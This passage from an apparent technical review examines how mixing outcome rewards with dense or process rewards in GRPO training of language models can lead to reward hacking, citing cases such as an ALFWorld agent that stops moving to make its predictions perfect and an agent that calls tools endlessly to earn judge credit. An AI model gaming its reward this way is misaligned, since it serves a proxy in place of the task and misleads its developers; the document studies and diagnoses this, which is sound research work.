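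| Dense reward | Right, highest total | Right, lower total | Wrong, highest total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed labels | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Differences | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Mean-centred labels | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

About 30% of the top-scoring solutions were wrong with summed labels, compared with about 21% with the difference method. The 44.8% of solutions that were right but not top-scoring with summed labels are weaker evidence of a problem, since many may have scored below longer solutions that were also right.

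The difference method's result probably depends on the weights. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong solution with a good first line totals 1, while a right solution with a bad first line totals 0. In the training runs of Gao and colleagues, a correct answer was worth 5 and the first step at most 1, so no wrong answer could have outscored a right one. The VersaPRM result therefore doesn't show that their repaired reward favoured wrong answers.

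The mean-centred method subtracts a solution's average step score from each of its steps. Ana's late slip, with scores of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.10, has an average of 0.68, so its steps get +0.30, +0.28 and −0.58. These always add up to zero, so only the answer check can make one solution's total higher than another's. The step scores have no effect if the trainer gives each response only its total, but they can still guide learning if it credits steps separately, because the faulty last step then gets −0.58. Forbes and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the dense reward according to whether the answer is right, and it ranked the solutions equally well.

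They didn't train a model with either method, and a guarantee about the best policy is weak evidence of what a model learns in a few hundred updates. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of potential-based shaping depends on the agent's initial estimates of its actions' values and on the task's rewards. Group normalisation can also turn even a small, bounded bonus into a large advantage.

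## What does varying the weight between the two rewards reveal?

Comparing a model trained only on the outcome reward with one trained on a mix of both rewards tests a single weighting. A sweep trains otherwise identical models at several values of the mixing weight λ, from 0 (outcome only) to 1 (dense only). If the dense reward causes a gain or a failure, the effect should change with λ in a way the proposed cause can explain.

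If the true reward rises steadily up to λ = 1, the dense score is probably a good guide by itself, at least for a run of that length. A peak at an intermediate λ suggests that the dense score helps, perhaps by providing a learning signal in groups where every answer is wrong, but that giving it too much weight rewards something other than success.

A sudden drop may mark a threshold at which wrong answers begin to earn more reward than right ones, or one run may have learned an exploit that the others did not. Repeating the runs on both sides of the drop helps separate these explanations, because a threshold in the reward should appear at the same weight each time.

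### When a wrong answer outranks a right one

Suppose a right answer has a dense score of d_right and a wrong one has d_wrong. With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, the wrong answer gets the higher hybrid reward when

λ·d_wrong > λ·d_right + (1 − λ)

Dividing by λ and rearranging gives

d_wrong − d_right > (1 − λ)/λ

The right-hand side is the lead that a wrong answer needs in the dense score.

| λ | Lead needed | Possible if dense scores run from 0 to 1? |
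|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | No, a tie at most |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | Yes, easily |

In the problem about Ana's pens, the rollout with the late slip had an average PRM score of 0.68. Suppose another rollout gives the right answer, 7, with no working and has a PRM score of 0.05. At λ = 0.5, the rollout with the right answer gets the higher combined reward, 0.53 to 0.34. At λ = 0.9, the one with the late slip does, 0.61 to 0.15. The order changes at λ ≈ 0.61.

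The safe range of λ shrinks when dense scores can fall outside 0 to 1. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by W, reversals become possible once λ exceeds 1/(1 + W). The critic's scores in the Stanford student project could range from −0.2 to 1.1, so W was 1.3 and the limit was about 0.43. The students' fixed hybrid used λ = 0.5, slightly too high to rule out reversals. Summed step scores have no upper limit, so no positive weight is safe. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a wrong answer needed a lead of 5, which enough filler steps could supply.

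*Mental-R1* (2026), which trains a model to assess mental health from text, gives the equivalent condition for a reward of ±α for format and ±η for the answer. A right answer in the wrong format earns more than a wrong answer in the right format only if η is greater than α. Gating also avoids the problem. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a correctly formatted wrong answer gets 0 and a right one gets between 1 and 1 + λ, so the right answer earns at least 1 more at every weight.

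A weight λ small enough to prevent wrong answers from outscoring right ones can still be harmful. When every answer in a group is wrong, the dense score alone determines which rollouts the update favours. Group normalisation can then cancel λ entirely, so a small λ may not weaken the dense score's effect.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a negative answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. They weighted the second reward from 0.1 to 0.5, so a wrong answer could at best tie with a right one. In every run, nearly 100% of the final answers were negative and the correctness reward fell to 0.02–0.03, compared with 0.31 for training on correctness alone.

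The smaller weights only delayed the collapse, so a sweep that stopped early would have wrongly suggested that a low weight was safe. The result also depended on the model. With a weight of 0.1, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 61.6% of problems at least once in four attempts, close to the 63.4% it solved when trained on the correctness reward alone. Because the second reward was a deliberately planted flaw and not a step score, these runs show that a small weight can fail to prevent collapse, but they don't show what usually happens.

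### A nearly steady rise on grade-school maths

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tested a range of weights that included each reward alone. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K using GRPO, with five rollouts per question and 580 training steps. Their dense reward was the share of solution steps whose calculation matched the reference solution, with a penalty for responses that had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

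The table gives accuracy on all 1,319 test questions. The last three columns come from a sample of 45 questions where the team examined the reasoning of four of the six models.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Steps matching the reference | Difference in number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.13% | 56% | 79% | 3.00 |
| Outcome only (λ = 0) | 53.75% | 40% | 77% | 3.64 |
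| Hybrid, λ = 0.1 | 49.30% | – | – | – |
| Hybrid, λ = 0.5 | 57.40% | – | – | – |
| Hybrid, λ = 0.9 | 61.10% | 60% | 84% | 3.49 |
| Process only (λ = 1) | 63.73% | 22% | 64% | 6.49 |

Apart from a dip at λ = 0.1, accuracy rises with the weight of the dense reward. This fits the way the reward is scored, since a program compares each calculation with a known solution and the model can't raise its score by persuading a judge. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer, so the process-only reward probably checks the answer indirectly. At λ = 0.9, a response with a wrong answer can outscore a correct one if its dense reward is just over 0.11 higher, but a response that matches most of the reference calculations will rarely end with the wrong number.

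The gain can't be attributed to density itself, because the reference steps also contain information that the outcome-only arm never receives. The length penalty is part of the process reward, so its strength also changes with λ. The improvement over the untrained model is also hard to interpret, because Palandye and colleagues describe that baseline as answering without step-by-step reasoning.

The dip at λ = 0.1 has no established explanation. This arm scored 4.45 points below the outcome-only arm, a gap of about 59 questions, which is more than the choice of test questions would usually produce. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards gave conflicting signals, and note that this arm stayed below the others throughout training. But they trained each arm only once, so the dip may be due to chance variation in training. The consistently low curve doesn't rule this out, because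 all its points come from the same run.

The conflict can't be that wrong answers outranked right ones, because at λ = 0.1 a wrong answer would need a lead of 9 to do so. Any explanation based on conflict must also account for why five times the weight on the same score helped. Several runs each at weights of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 would show whether the dip is real.

According to the paper's abstract, process-only training produced more valid steps than outcome-only training and solutions closer in length to the reference. The detailed results show the opposite. Only 10 of the 45 process-only solutions had valid reasoning, compared with 18 for outcome-only and 27 for the hybrid with λ = 0.9. The process-only solutions also differed most from the reference in length. The abstract's description fits the λ = 0.9 hybrid instead.

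With so few questions, the gap between 10 and 18 could be due to chance, but the gap between 10 and 27 probably isn't. Putting a tenth of the weight on the final answer may therefore have made the reasoning much sounder while lowering accuracy by 2.6 points.

The process-only result does not look like reward hacking, even though the model wrote long solutions that often repeated or contradicted themselves. Only 64% of its steps matched the reference, a smaller share than before training, and a model that had learned to exploit the step score should do well on that measure. The sample has a larger share of hard problems than the full test set, which may lower the figure, but this applies to every arm. A log of the process reward during training would show whether the model ever got better at earning it.

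### A sweep in which no fixed weight helped

The sweep in *VeriGate* used scores from a learned PRM and a different formula, which adds the outcome reward to the score of every step:

step reward = PRM score + w · R_outcome

The paper multiplies the outcome reward by a weight λ, so a larger λ means relatively less dense feedback. It tested λ values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which make the dense reward's share of the total weight 1, 0.8, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.5. Increasing the outcome weight didn't improve accuracy consistently, and sometimes reduced it, particularly on GSM8K and on AMC, a set of high-school competition problems.

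The paper cites this as support for its main method, which uses the PRM only when every rollout for a prompt fails. The sweep is too narrow to establish that conclusion, because the dense share never fell below one half and a smaller share might have worked better.

Because the outcome reward is added at every step, the sweep may also have favoured long solutions more strongly as w increased. If the trainer sums the rewards from each step onwards, as it does in the main method, the total for the first step includes the outcome reward ten times in a correct ten-step solution but only three times in a correct three-step one.

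The two studies also disagree about which reward works better when it gets all the weight. For Palandye and colleagues, process-only training beat outcome-only training by 10 points on GSM8K. In *VeriGate*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 67.7% when trained only on PRM scores and 71.1% when trained only on outcomes. A plausible reason is that Palandye and colleagues computed the dense score from reference solutions, while *VeriGate* used a neural network. The PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on a standard set of MATH problems but much less well on harder ones.

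### A peak in the middle

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) varied the weight between an outcome reward and a dense reward, found that results peaked at an intermediate weight, and examined what happened on each side of the peak. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to persuade a person simulated by another language model to accept a proposal. The outcome reward depended on the simulated person's final decision and a judge's score for the persuader's strategy. For the dense reward, they asked the simulated person three yes-or-no questions after each turn, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal, and rewarded any shift towards yes.

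The training reward was the outcome reward plus the dense reward multiplied by a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1 (λ = 0, 1/3 or 1/2). The table shows how often the simulated person fully accepted the proposal in 120 held-out scenarios.

| λ | After 60 steps | Best saved version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7% | 35.8% |
| 1/3 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 1/2 | 25.0% | 30.0% |

A separate arm trained only on the dense reward reached 19.2%. Comparing the models after 60 steps exaggerates the middle weight's advantage over the outcome-only reward, because the outcome-only model was still improving and reached its best result at step 80. The middle weight still scores highest when each run is judged by its best checkpoint, although the team trained only one model at each weight.

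With too little dense feedback, many groups of rollouts provided no learning signal. In the outcome-only run, all four rollouts had the same outcome reward in 21% of groups, and this share grew to about 35% late in training. At the middle weight, the dense reward restored a learning signal to 83% of the groups with identical outcome rewards.

With too much weight on the dense reward, the model learned to win sympathy without getting a decision. The dense reward was nearly the same for full and conditional acceptance, with average totals of 0.479 and 0.461 per conversation. Among the 5,108 turns that the team labelled, questions about the person's concerns earned the most dense reward but had no clear link to acceptance. Turns that spelled out who would do what, and by when, earned the least, even though they had the strongest link to acceptance.

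This damage probably came from the credit given to individual turns, where the two rewards often disagreed. The dense reward was too small to reverse the ranking of outcomes. Even at the highest weight, the dense totals of two conversations in the same scenario could differ by at most 1, whereas full acceptance earned 2 more than conditional acceptance.

Liu and colleagues also show why researchers shouldn't choose λ from training results. The highest of the three weights did worst on held-out scenarios, even though it looked best in the training conversations, where acceptance peaked at 58.3%, compared with 52.1% for the middle weight.

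*SCRIBE* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter model to use tools, reports accuracy on 500 MATH problems of 92.1% at λ = 0.1, 95.8% at 0.3, 91.0% at 0.5 and 82.7% at 0.7. Scores on a competition-maths test and a tool-use test also peaked at 0.3. The steepest falls on the two maths tests came between 0.5 and 0.7, where reversals become possible if the process scores run from 0 to 1. The sweep has no arm at λ = 0, so it can't show that the best hybrid beats an outcome-only reward.

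The best weight may not carry over to another model or task. *OASES* (2026) trained a search agent on multi-step questions and found that the best process weight was 0.6 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 with a 14-billion one. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* swept λ from 0 to 1 in a gated reward and found that its effect varied with the kind of reasoning. Performance on abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of the evidence, fell below its pre-training level at λ = 0 and recovered at 0.2, while the gain on deductive problems was largest at 0.8.

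Even for a single model, the effect of changing the weight depends on the test. *TimeThink* (2026) rewarded a video model for identifying the relevant moments in a clip. Raising the weight on this process reward from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the model's score for locating events from 52.8 to 54.5, but weights of 0.7 and above slightly reduced its accuracy on general questions about videos. A sweep that measured only event location, the skill closest to the process reward, would have missed this decline.

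### Changing the weight during training

Training with a fixed weight shows the combined effect of dense feedback over the whole run. If the feedback helps early and does harm later, the two effects can cancel out in the final score. Changing the weight partway through can separate them.

The clearest example is the video-editing study by Zhao and colleagues, which compared a fixed process weight with one reduced to zero between updates 20 and 30. A judge model scored each of the agent's turns −1, 0 or +1, giving credit for things like finding new information relevant to the task. The trainer normalised these scores separately from the outcome reward before adding them. The weight fell fastest at first, from 0.5 to about 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25.

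| Reward | Overall score | Score on longest tasks | Rollouts cut off | Tool calls per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Process weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 100 |

With the fixed weight, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often used up its budget before delivering an edit. It then got no outcome reward, but the judge could still score its individual turns highly. This is how process scores could keep rising while task completion fell.

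Reducing the weight to zero largely fixed the problem, although the agent still ran out of budget more often than with an outcome reward alone. The evidence that the process reward late in training caused the damage is fairly strong, because the reduced-weight run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, so the two runs had identical histories until then. Any harm already done by that point was evidently reversible.

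Early process feedback also seems to have a lasting benefit. On the longest tasks, which involve adding sound and transitions to a finished picture edit, the agent trained with the schedule scored 0.293, compared with 0.201 for the agent trained only on the outcome reward, even though both arms used only the outcome reward for the last 20 updates. On the three shorter task types, the two arms were nearly level, averaging 0.568 and 0.559. Zhao and colleagues trained each arm once and chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run's reward curves, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

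The two arms also differ in the total amount of process feedback, not just its timing. Over all 50 updates, the weights sum to 25 in the fixed arm and about 11 in the scheduled arm. A constant weight of 0.22 would supply the same total as the schedule. If an arm with that weight also avoided the endless tool calls, the original weight was too high. If it failed in the same way but later, the timing matters, and process feedback is useful mainly at the start. An arm that started with the outcome reward and added process feedback after update 30 would also test whether timing matters.

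## Why can a small dense reward dominate training whatever its weight?

Under standard GRPO, lowering the weight λ of an imperfect dense reward often does not reduce its influence on training, because the trainer divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. When only the dense reward varies within a group, this division removes λ from the update.

### How the weight cancels

In an all-wrong group, every outcome reward is 0, so rollout i gets a reward of λ·d_i, where d_i is its dense score. The mean reward is λ times the mean dense score d̄, and the standard deviation is λ times the standard deviation s of the dense scores. The advantage is therefore

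A_i = λ(d_i − d̄) / (λs + ε) = (d_i − d̄) / (s + ε/λ)

The constant ε is tiny, often 10⁻⁶, so the ε/λ term is negligible for any ordinary weight and λ disappears.

Suppose four wrong answers have dense scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.224. The last two columns of the table show mean-only normalisation, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

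| Dense score | Reward, λ = 0.5 | Reward, λ = 0.01 | Standard advantage, either weight | Mean-only, λ = 0.5 | Mean-only, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.002 | −1.34 | −0.15 | −0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.004 | −0.45 | −0.05 | −0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.006 | +0.45 | +0.05 | +0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.008 | +1.34 | +0.15 | +0.003 |

Cutting λ to a fiftieth of its value leaves the standard advantages unchanged. λ would have to be about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ to halve them. These advantages are also large. With an outcome reward, a single right answer among four gets an advantage of +1.73, and with the dense reward, the best of four wrong answers gets more than three-quarters of that.

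The same cancellation occurs when all the answers are right. Each reward is then λ·d_i + (1 − λ), and subtracting the mean removes the constant 1 − λ. Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive this in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* for a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained on maths problems without reference answers. The model got +1 for agreeing with the majority answer and −1 otherwise, plus an adjustment of at most 0.05 that depended on how its uncertainty varied over the response. In unanimous groups, the adjustment alone produced full-sized advantages, even if the unanimous answer was wrong. The amplification did no visible harm in their short runs, where average accuracy on four benchmarks was about 2 percentage points higher than without the adjustment.

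In groups with both right and wrong answers, λ matters because the outcome reward varies too. Suppose the answer with a dense score of 0.4 is right and the other three are wrong. At λ = 0.5, the right answer gets +1.50, and the wrong ones get −1.27, −0.35 and +0.12, from lowest dense score to highest. At λ = 0.01, the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58, nearly the same as with the outcome reward alone. With a small λ, the model therefore gets almost only outcome feedback on questions it sometimes solves, and only dense feedback on questions it always or never solves. The difficulty of the training questions can affect the dense reward's influence as much as λ does.

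Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel a reward's effect. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a bonus that multiplies the reward of every correct rollout in a group by the same factor. If each right answer earns 1.3 instead of 1 and wrong answers still earn 0, the differences from the mean and the standard deviation both grow by 30%, so the advantages stay the same. An ablation of such a bonus would make its content look useless, even though the bonus had no effect on the advantages used to train the model.

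### Right answers with negative advantages

Any rollout with a below-average reward gets a negative advantage, even if its answer is right. If all four answers in the table were right, two of them would still get advantages of −1.34 and −0.45. With an outcome reward alone, all four would get an advantage of zero.

This can also happen in mixed groups, at weights too small for a wrong answer to outrank a right one. Suppose six of eight rollouts solve the problem about Ana's pens and have dense scores of 1. Another gives the right answer with no working and has a dense score of 0.05, and the last is wrong and scores 0. At λ = 0.5, the right answer with no working gets a reward of 0.525. This is below the group's average of about 0.82, so that answer's advantage is −0.84.

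Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, analyse this problem for models that write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. They argue that a right answer gets a negative advantage only if the right answers' average reward is below the whole group's average. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the problem is more common than it implies. In the pens example, the right answers average 0.93, well above the group's average, and one of them still gets a negative advantage.

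They also trained an 8-billion-parameter prover with different rewards and report averages of 10 runs. The combined reward weights correctness, brevity and lack of repetition equally. The table shows the pass rate on MiniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, and the number of problems solved on two harder sets.

| Training | MiniF2F | MathOlympiadBench | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 60 | 25 |
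| Correctness only | 84.8% | 61 | 27 |
| Combined reward, standard GRPO | 83.2% | 59 | 24 |
| Combined reward, correctness sets the sign | 85.3% | 62 | 31 |

Standard GRPO with the combined reward left the model slightly worse on all three sets than it was before training. In the last arm, when few of a group's proofs were correct, correctness alone determined the sign of an advantage, and the other rewards changed only its size.

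On MathOlympiadBench, the last arm shortened the average output nearly as much as standard GRPO did, to about 15,600 tokens compared with 14,900, and solved more problems. This supports the explanation that negative advantages, rather than a trade-off between brevity and correctness, caused the losses under standard GRPO. The evidence isn't conclusive, because 30% of the last arm's training problems were especially hard, compared with 20% for the other trained arms. Yan and colleagues also don't report how often a correct proof got a negative advantage.

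### What happens with only two rollouts

With two rollouts per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the reward difference and keeps only which rollout scored higher. The mean lies halfway between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the gap is 0.9 or 0.001. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives ±0.71.)

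The Stanford student project used two rollouts per question. The table shows which response each of its rewards favoured, assuming standard normalisation and leaving out the length penalty.

| Pair of answers | Outcome only | Dense only | Fixed hybrid, λ = 0.5 | Gated hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | Neither | Critic's choice | Critic's choice | Neither |
| One right | The right one | Critic's choice | The right one, unless the critic prefers the wrong one by more than 1 | The right one |
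| Both right | Neither | Critic's choice | Critic's choice | Critic's choice |

On GSM8K, the fixed hybrid scored 16 points higher than the dense-only arm. The two rewards produce the same update whenever both answers are wrong or both are right, so apart from chance and the length penalty, the gap can only have started with pairs where the critic rated a wrong answer at least as highly as a right one. The students could have tested this by counting such pairs.

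On the harder MATH problems, the gated hybrid scored 9 points higher than the fixed hybrid. These rewards differ mainly when both answers are wrong, so if the gap is real, it suggests that learning from the critic's ranking of wrong answers hurt performance. The gated hybrid's 7-point lead over the outcome-only arm would have to come from pairs where both answers were right.

The length penalty was also stronger than it looks. The hybrid reward gave the critic's scores half weight and deducted 0.3 from responses that were too long. If two answers were both wrong and only the one the critic scored higher was too long, the deduction reversed their ranking whenever the critic's scores differed by less than 0.6.

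A sweep of λ would have been uninformative in this set-up. No wrong answer could outrank a right one until λ exceeded about 0.43. Without the length penalty, every positive weight below that limit would have produced the same updates, and any differences between the arms would have been due to chance. This would not hold if the students' software used mean-only normalisation, because the updates would then depend on the size of the gap between two rewards.

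### An agent that learned to stay where nothing changes

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested the cancellation directly in ALFWorld, a text simulation where an agent types commands to do household tasks. Each episode lasts up to 50 steps and earns a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 updates, with four rollouts for each of eight tasks per update.

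For the dense reward, the agent had to predict features of its next observation, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program gave each prediction a score Φ_t between 0 and 1 and paid

c·(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

with a coefficient c of 0.1. Over an episode these differences telescope, so they add up to at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but Φ depends on the agent's own predictions, so the usual guarantee doesn't apply.

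Success rose to 34.4% by update 25, started to fall around update 45 and reached zero at update 85. By the end, the agent's predictions were perfectly accurate and every episode ran to the 50-step limit. Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter version and found that it visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model. It repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. An agent that stays in place and repeats its actions can easily predict what it will observe, because little changes. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

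Reducing the coefficient didn't help. Wang tried values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, which correspond to λ of about 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. The final success rates were 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%, and the largest advantages in all-wrong groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2.

Advantages this large are impossible when a trainer normalises only four rewards, because the maximum is then 1.5 or 1.73, depending on how the software calculates the standard deviation. This trainer treated each step as a separate sample and normalised up to 200 of them together, which raises the maximum to about 14. Treating steps separately also meant that the small episode total gave no protection, because the trainer divided by the spread of the individual step rewards, which kept fluctuating, and never by the spread of the totals.

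The collapse then reinforced itself. As the agent became more predictable, it succeeded less often, which produced more all-wrong groups and gave the prediction reward more influence over the updates. In a run with eight rollouts per task, the share of all-wrong groups rose from between 50% and 60% to 100%, at which point the task reward no longer affected the updates. Larger groups didn't prevent the collapse. Success reached zero at update 85 with four rollouts, 135 with eight and 80 with sixteen.

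The sweep doesn't prove that the prediction reward was the only source of pressure toward collapse, because the agent also lost 0.1 for each invalid action. At the lowest value of the coefficient λ, that penalty was ten times the largest possible prediction reward, so it may have caused most of the reward variation within groups that had invalid actions. Wang acknowledges that a group dominated by the penalty would also be insensitive to λ. The baseline runs are better evidence because they had the same penalty and never collapsed.

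### Which ingredient caused the collapse?

Wang then changed one part of the setup at a time. The first column of results averages the last six checks during training, each on 32 episodes. The second column comes from a larger test of 140 tasks, which Wang ran for only some arms.

| Arm | Success during training | 140-task test |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, standard normalisation | 49.5% | 42.9% |
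| Prediction reward, standard normalisation | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, mean-only normalisation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Outcome only, mean-only normalisation | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-wrong groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Random reward with matched variance | 23.4% | – |
| Prediction reward withdrawn early | 40.1% | – |

Success was 1.0% in the arm where the trainer divided by the standard deviation and 51.6% in the arm where it did not. The arms were otherwise identical, so the collapse required that division. The collapse also required the all-wrong groups, since dropping them prevented it, and the prediction reward, since the baseline without that reward did not collapse.

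Four other optimisers gave results consistent with this explanation, though mostly from single runs. Training collapsed with the one that also divided by a within-group standard deviation. It didn't collapse with the two that didn't divide rewards within groups, or with the one that divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

Dropping the all-wrong groups seems to have lowered the score by about 10 points relative to the baseline. Wang attributes this partly to discarding 23% to 77% of the samples at each update. The difference may also be due to chance. Another baseline run with a different random seed scored 39.1%, and in the 140-task test the arm that dropped these groups scored only 2 points below the baseline.

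The random reward helps separate hacking from noise. It varied from step to step as much as the prediction reward did, but the agent couldn't control it. With it, success fell by about half but didn't collapse, so amplifying a useless signal is harmful in itself. The complete collapse seems to require a signal that the agent can learn to exploit.

With mean-only normalisation, adding the prediction reward made no measurable difference. Without division by the standard deviation, completing the task was worth at least 100 times as much as the whole prediction reward, so the prediction reward had little influence on training. The result therefore doesn't show that learning to predict is useless.

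Groups with only small differences in outcome can evidently cause collapse too, not just all-wrong groups. Wang repeated the test in WebShop, a simulated online shop that gives graded scores for how well a purchase matches a request. The prediction reward again reduced success to 1.0% under standard normalisation, compared with 59.4% under mean-only normalisation and 60.4% for the baseline.

### Warning signs and early withdrawal

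Wang also devised a rule that warns of a coming collapse once a run has met three conditions: entropy has fallen, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, then tested the rule on 14 others. It warned of all three collapses among those 14 runs, 73, 53 and 13 updates in advance, and raised one false alarm in the 11 runs that didn't collapse.

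Entropy alone would have been misleading because it also fell sharply in the successful mean-only run. The combined rule works better because it requires a nearly perfect proxy reward together with episodes that never finish. Three collapses are too few to estimate how reliable the rule is, and another task would need its own version.

Gradually withdrawing the prediction reward failed. Success began to decline when the coefficient had only fallen from 0.1 to about 0.068, and the agent never recovered, even though the coefficient was below 0.01 for roughly the last 30 updates. This happened because of the cancellation, which keeps the pressure in an all-wrong group almost the same until the coefficient is practically zero. A faster schedule that reached zero while success was still rising avoided the collapse and ended at 40.1% success.

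The schedule in Zhao and colleagues' video-editing study could take effect gradually because their trainer normalised the process scores separately and applied the weight afterwards. Wang tested a similar arrangement, which prevented the collapse, but two runs scored only 27.9% and 32.1% on the 140-task test, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for baselines with the same seeds. Separate normalisation still stretches tiny differences in the dense scores to a standard size, and the weight then only limits that size.

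Switching to mean-only normalisation after the collapse didn't help either. Success stayed at zero for another 50 updates, because an agent that never succeeds gets no useful signal from the task reward. A mean-only arm therefore has to start from the original model.

### When dividing by the standard deviation helps

Standard normalisation can help because a small difference in reward can be real and important. If one answer in eight is right, dividing by the standard deviation raises its advantage from +0.875 to +2.65, so the model learns more from a rare success. When every answer in a group is wrong, an accurate dense score may be the only useful information. At λ = 0.01, mean-only normalisation gives the best answer in the earlier example an advantage of only +0.003, which removes most of the dense reward's benefit as well as its danger.

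Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat each reward as a response's true quality plus noise. The variance within a group is then roughly

variance of true quality + variance of noise

Dividing by the standard deviation mostly amplifies real differences when the first term is much larger, but mostly noise when the responses are nearly equal in quality.

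Their experiments support the warning more clearly than the benefit. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model on scores from a learned reward model, removing the division raised its win rate on a test of general instructions from 48.7% to 52.6%. Removing it made little difference on maths problems with exact 0-or-1 rewards.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the problem with two groups of rewards, {0, 0.5, 1} and {0.45, 0.5, 0.55}. Standard normalisation gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, although the rewards in the first group differ by ten times as much. With a dense hybrid reward, mean-only normalisation led to faster improvement and a higher peak, but the paper measured these gains on the reward itself, so the result can't rule out hacking.

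The effect of removing the division by the standard deviation varies between studies. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 85% on arithmetic puzzles without the division and 60% with it, while a 3-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several forms of normalisation on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter model, and average scores after 80 steps ranged only from 49.7% to 53.7%. Mean-only normalisation is therefore more useful as a diagnostic test than as an improvement for every setup.

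### What to add to an ablation

A study that uses standard normalisation should repeat its outcome-only and hybrid arms with mean-only normalisation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO, an existing published variant, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. If a failure disappears in the mean-only hybrid, amplification probably caused it, and a smaller λ might not have helped. If the failure remains, the dense reward is probably harmful even at its intended size.

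The mean-only outcome arm is necessary because changing the normalisation can affect accuracy by itself. In the 140-task test, the mean-only arm with the prediction reward scored 10 points above the standard baseline, while the mean-only outcome arm scored 15 points above it. Without the outcome arm, the 10-point gain would have seemed to come from the prediction reward.

When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. A mean-only arm with the same learning rate may therefore avoid hacking only because it learns more slowly.

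Researchers should also log the variance of each weighted reward within each group, because a dense reward can control most of the updates even while its average stays small throughout a run. Wang logged only averages, and so couldn't measure how much of the variation came from predictions and how much from the penalty for invalid actions. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives another reason to log variance. It proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that, other things being equal, is inversely proportional to the reward variance for a prompt.

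Researchers have to track the variance over time, because a dense reward can stop varying once the model has mastered it. Wang also rewarded agents for expressing confidence, which they quickly learned to do all the time, and the run didn't collapse. A reward for improvements in prediction accuracy should have faded in the same way, but accuracy levelled off at about 92%, the reward kept varying, and the success rate ended at 28.1%.

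Finally, ablations should report each arm's shares of all-wrong and all-right groups throughout training, and how the trainer handled those groups. In the ALFWorld study, the share of all-wrong groups fell to about 25% in healthy runs and rose to 100% in the collapsed runs where it was logged. Some trainers discard groups with identical rewards or replace them with new samples, which can affect the arms unequally. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) resampled such groups in its dense arms but not in its binary arm, to show how learning stalls under a binary reward. Any difference in final performance therefore combines the effects of the dense reward and the resampling. A binary arm with resampling would separate them.

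## Does restricting when the dense reward counts stop the hacking?

Group normalisation can cancel the mixing weight λ, so controlling which responses can earn an imperfect dense reward is a more direct way to limit it. A gate usually reserves the reward for correct answers. The gate also works as an ablation, because if accuracy recovers when wrong answers stop earning dense credit, that credit was probably causing the harm. An experiment on code supports this explanation fairly well. But other experiments improved accuracy by giving dense credit only when every answer was wrong, so dense credit for wrong answers isn't always harmful.

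### Three rewards for the same four answers

Let o be the outcome reward (1 or 0) and d the dense score. The three designs are:

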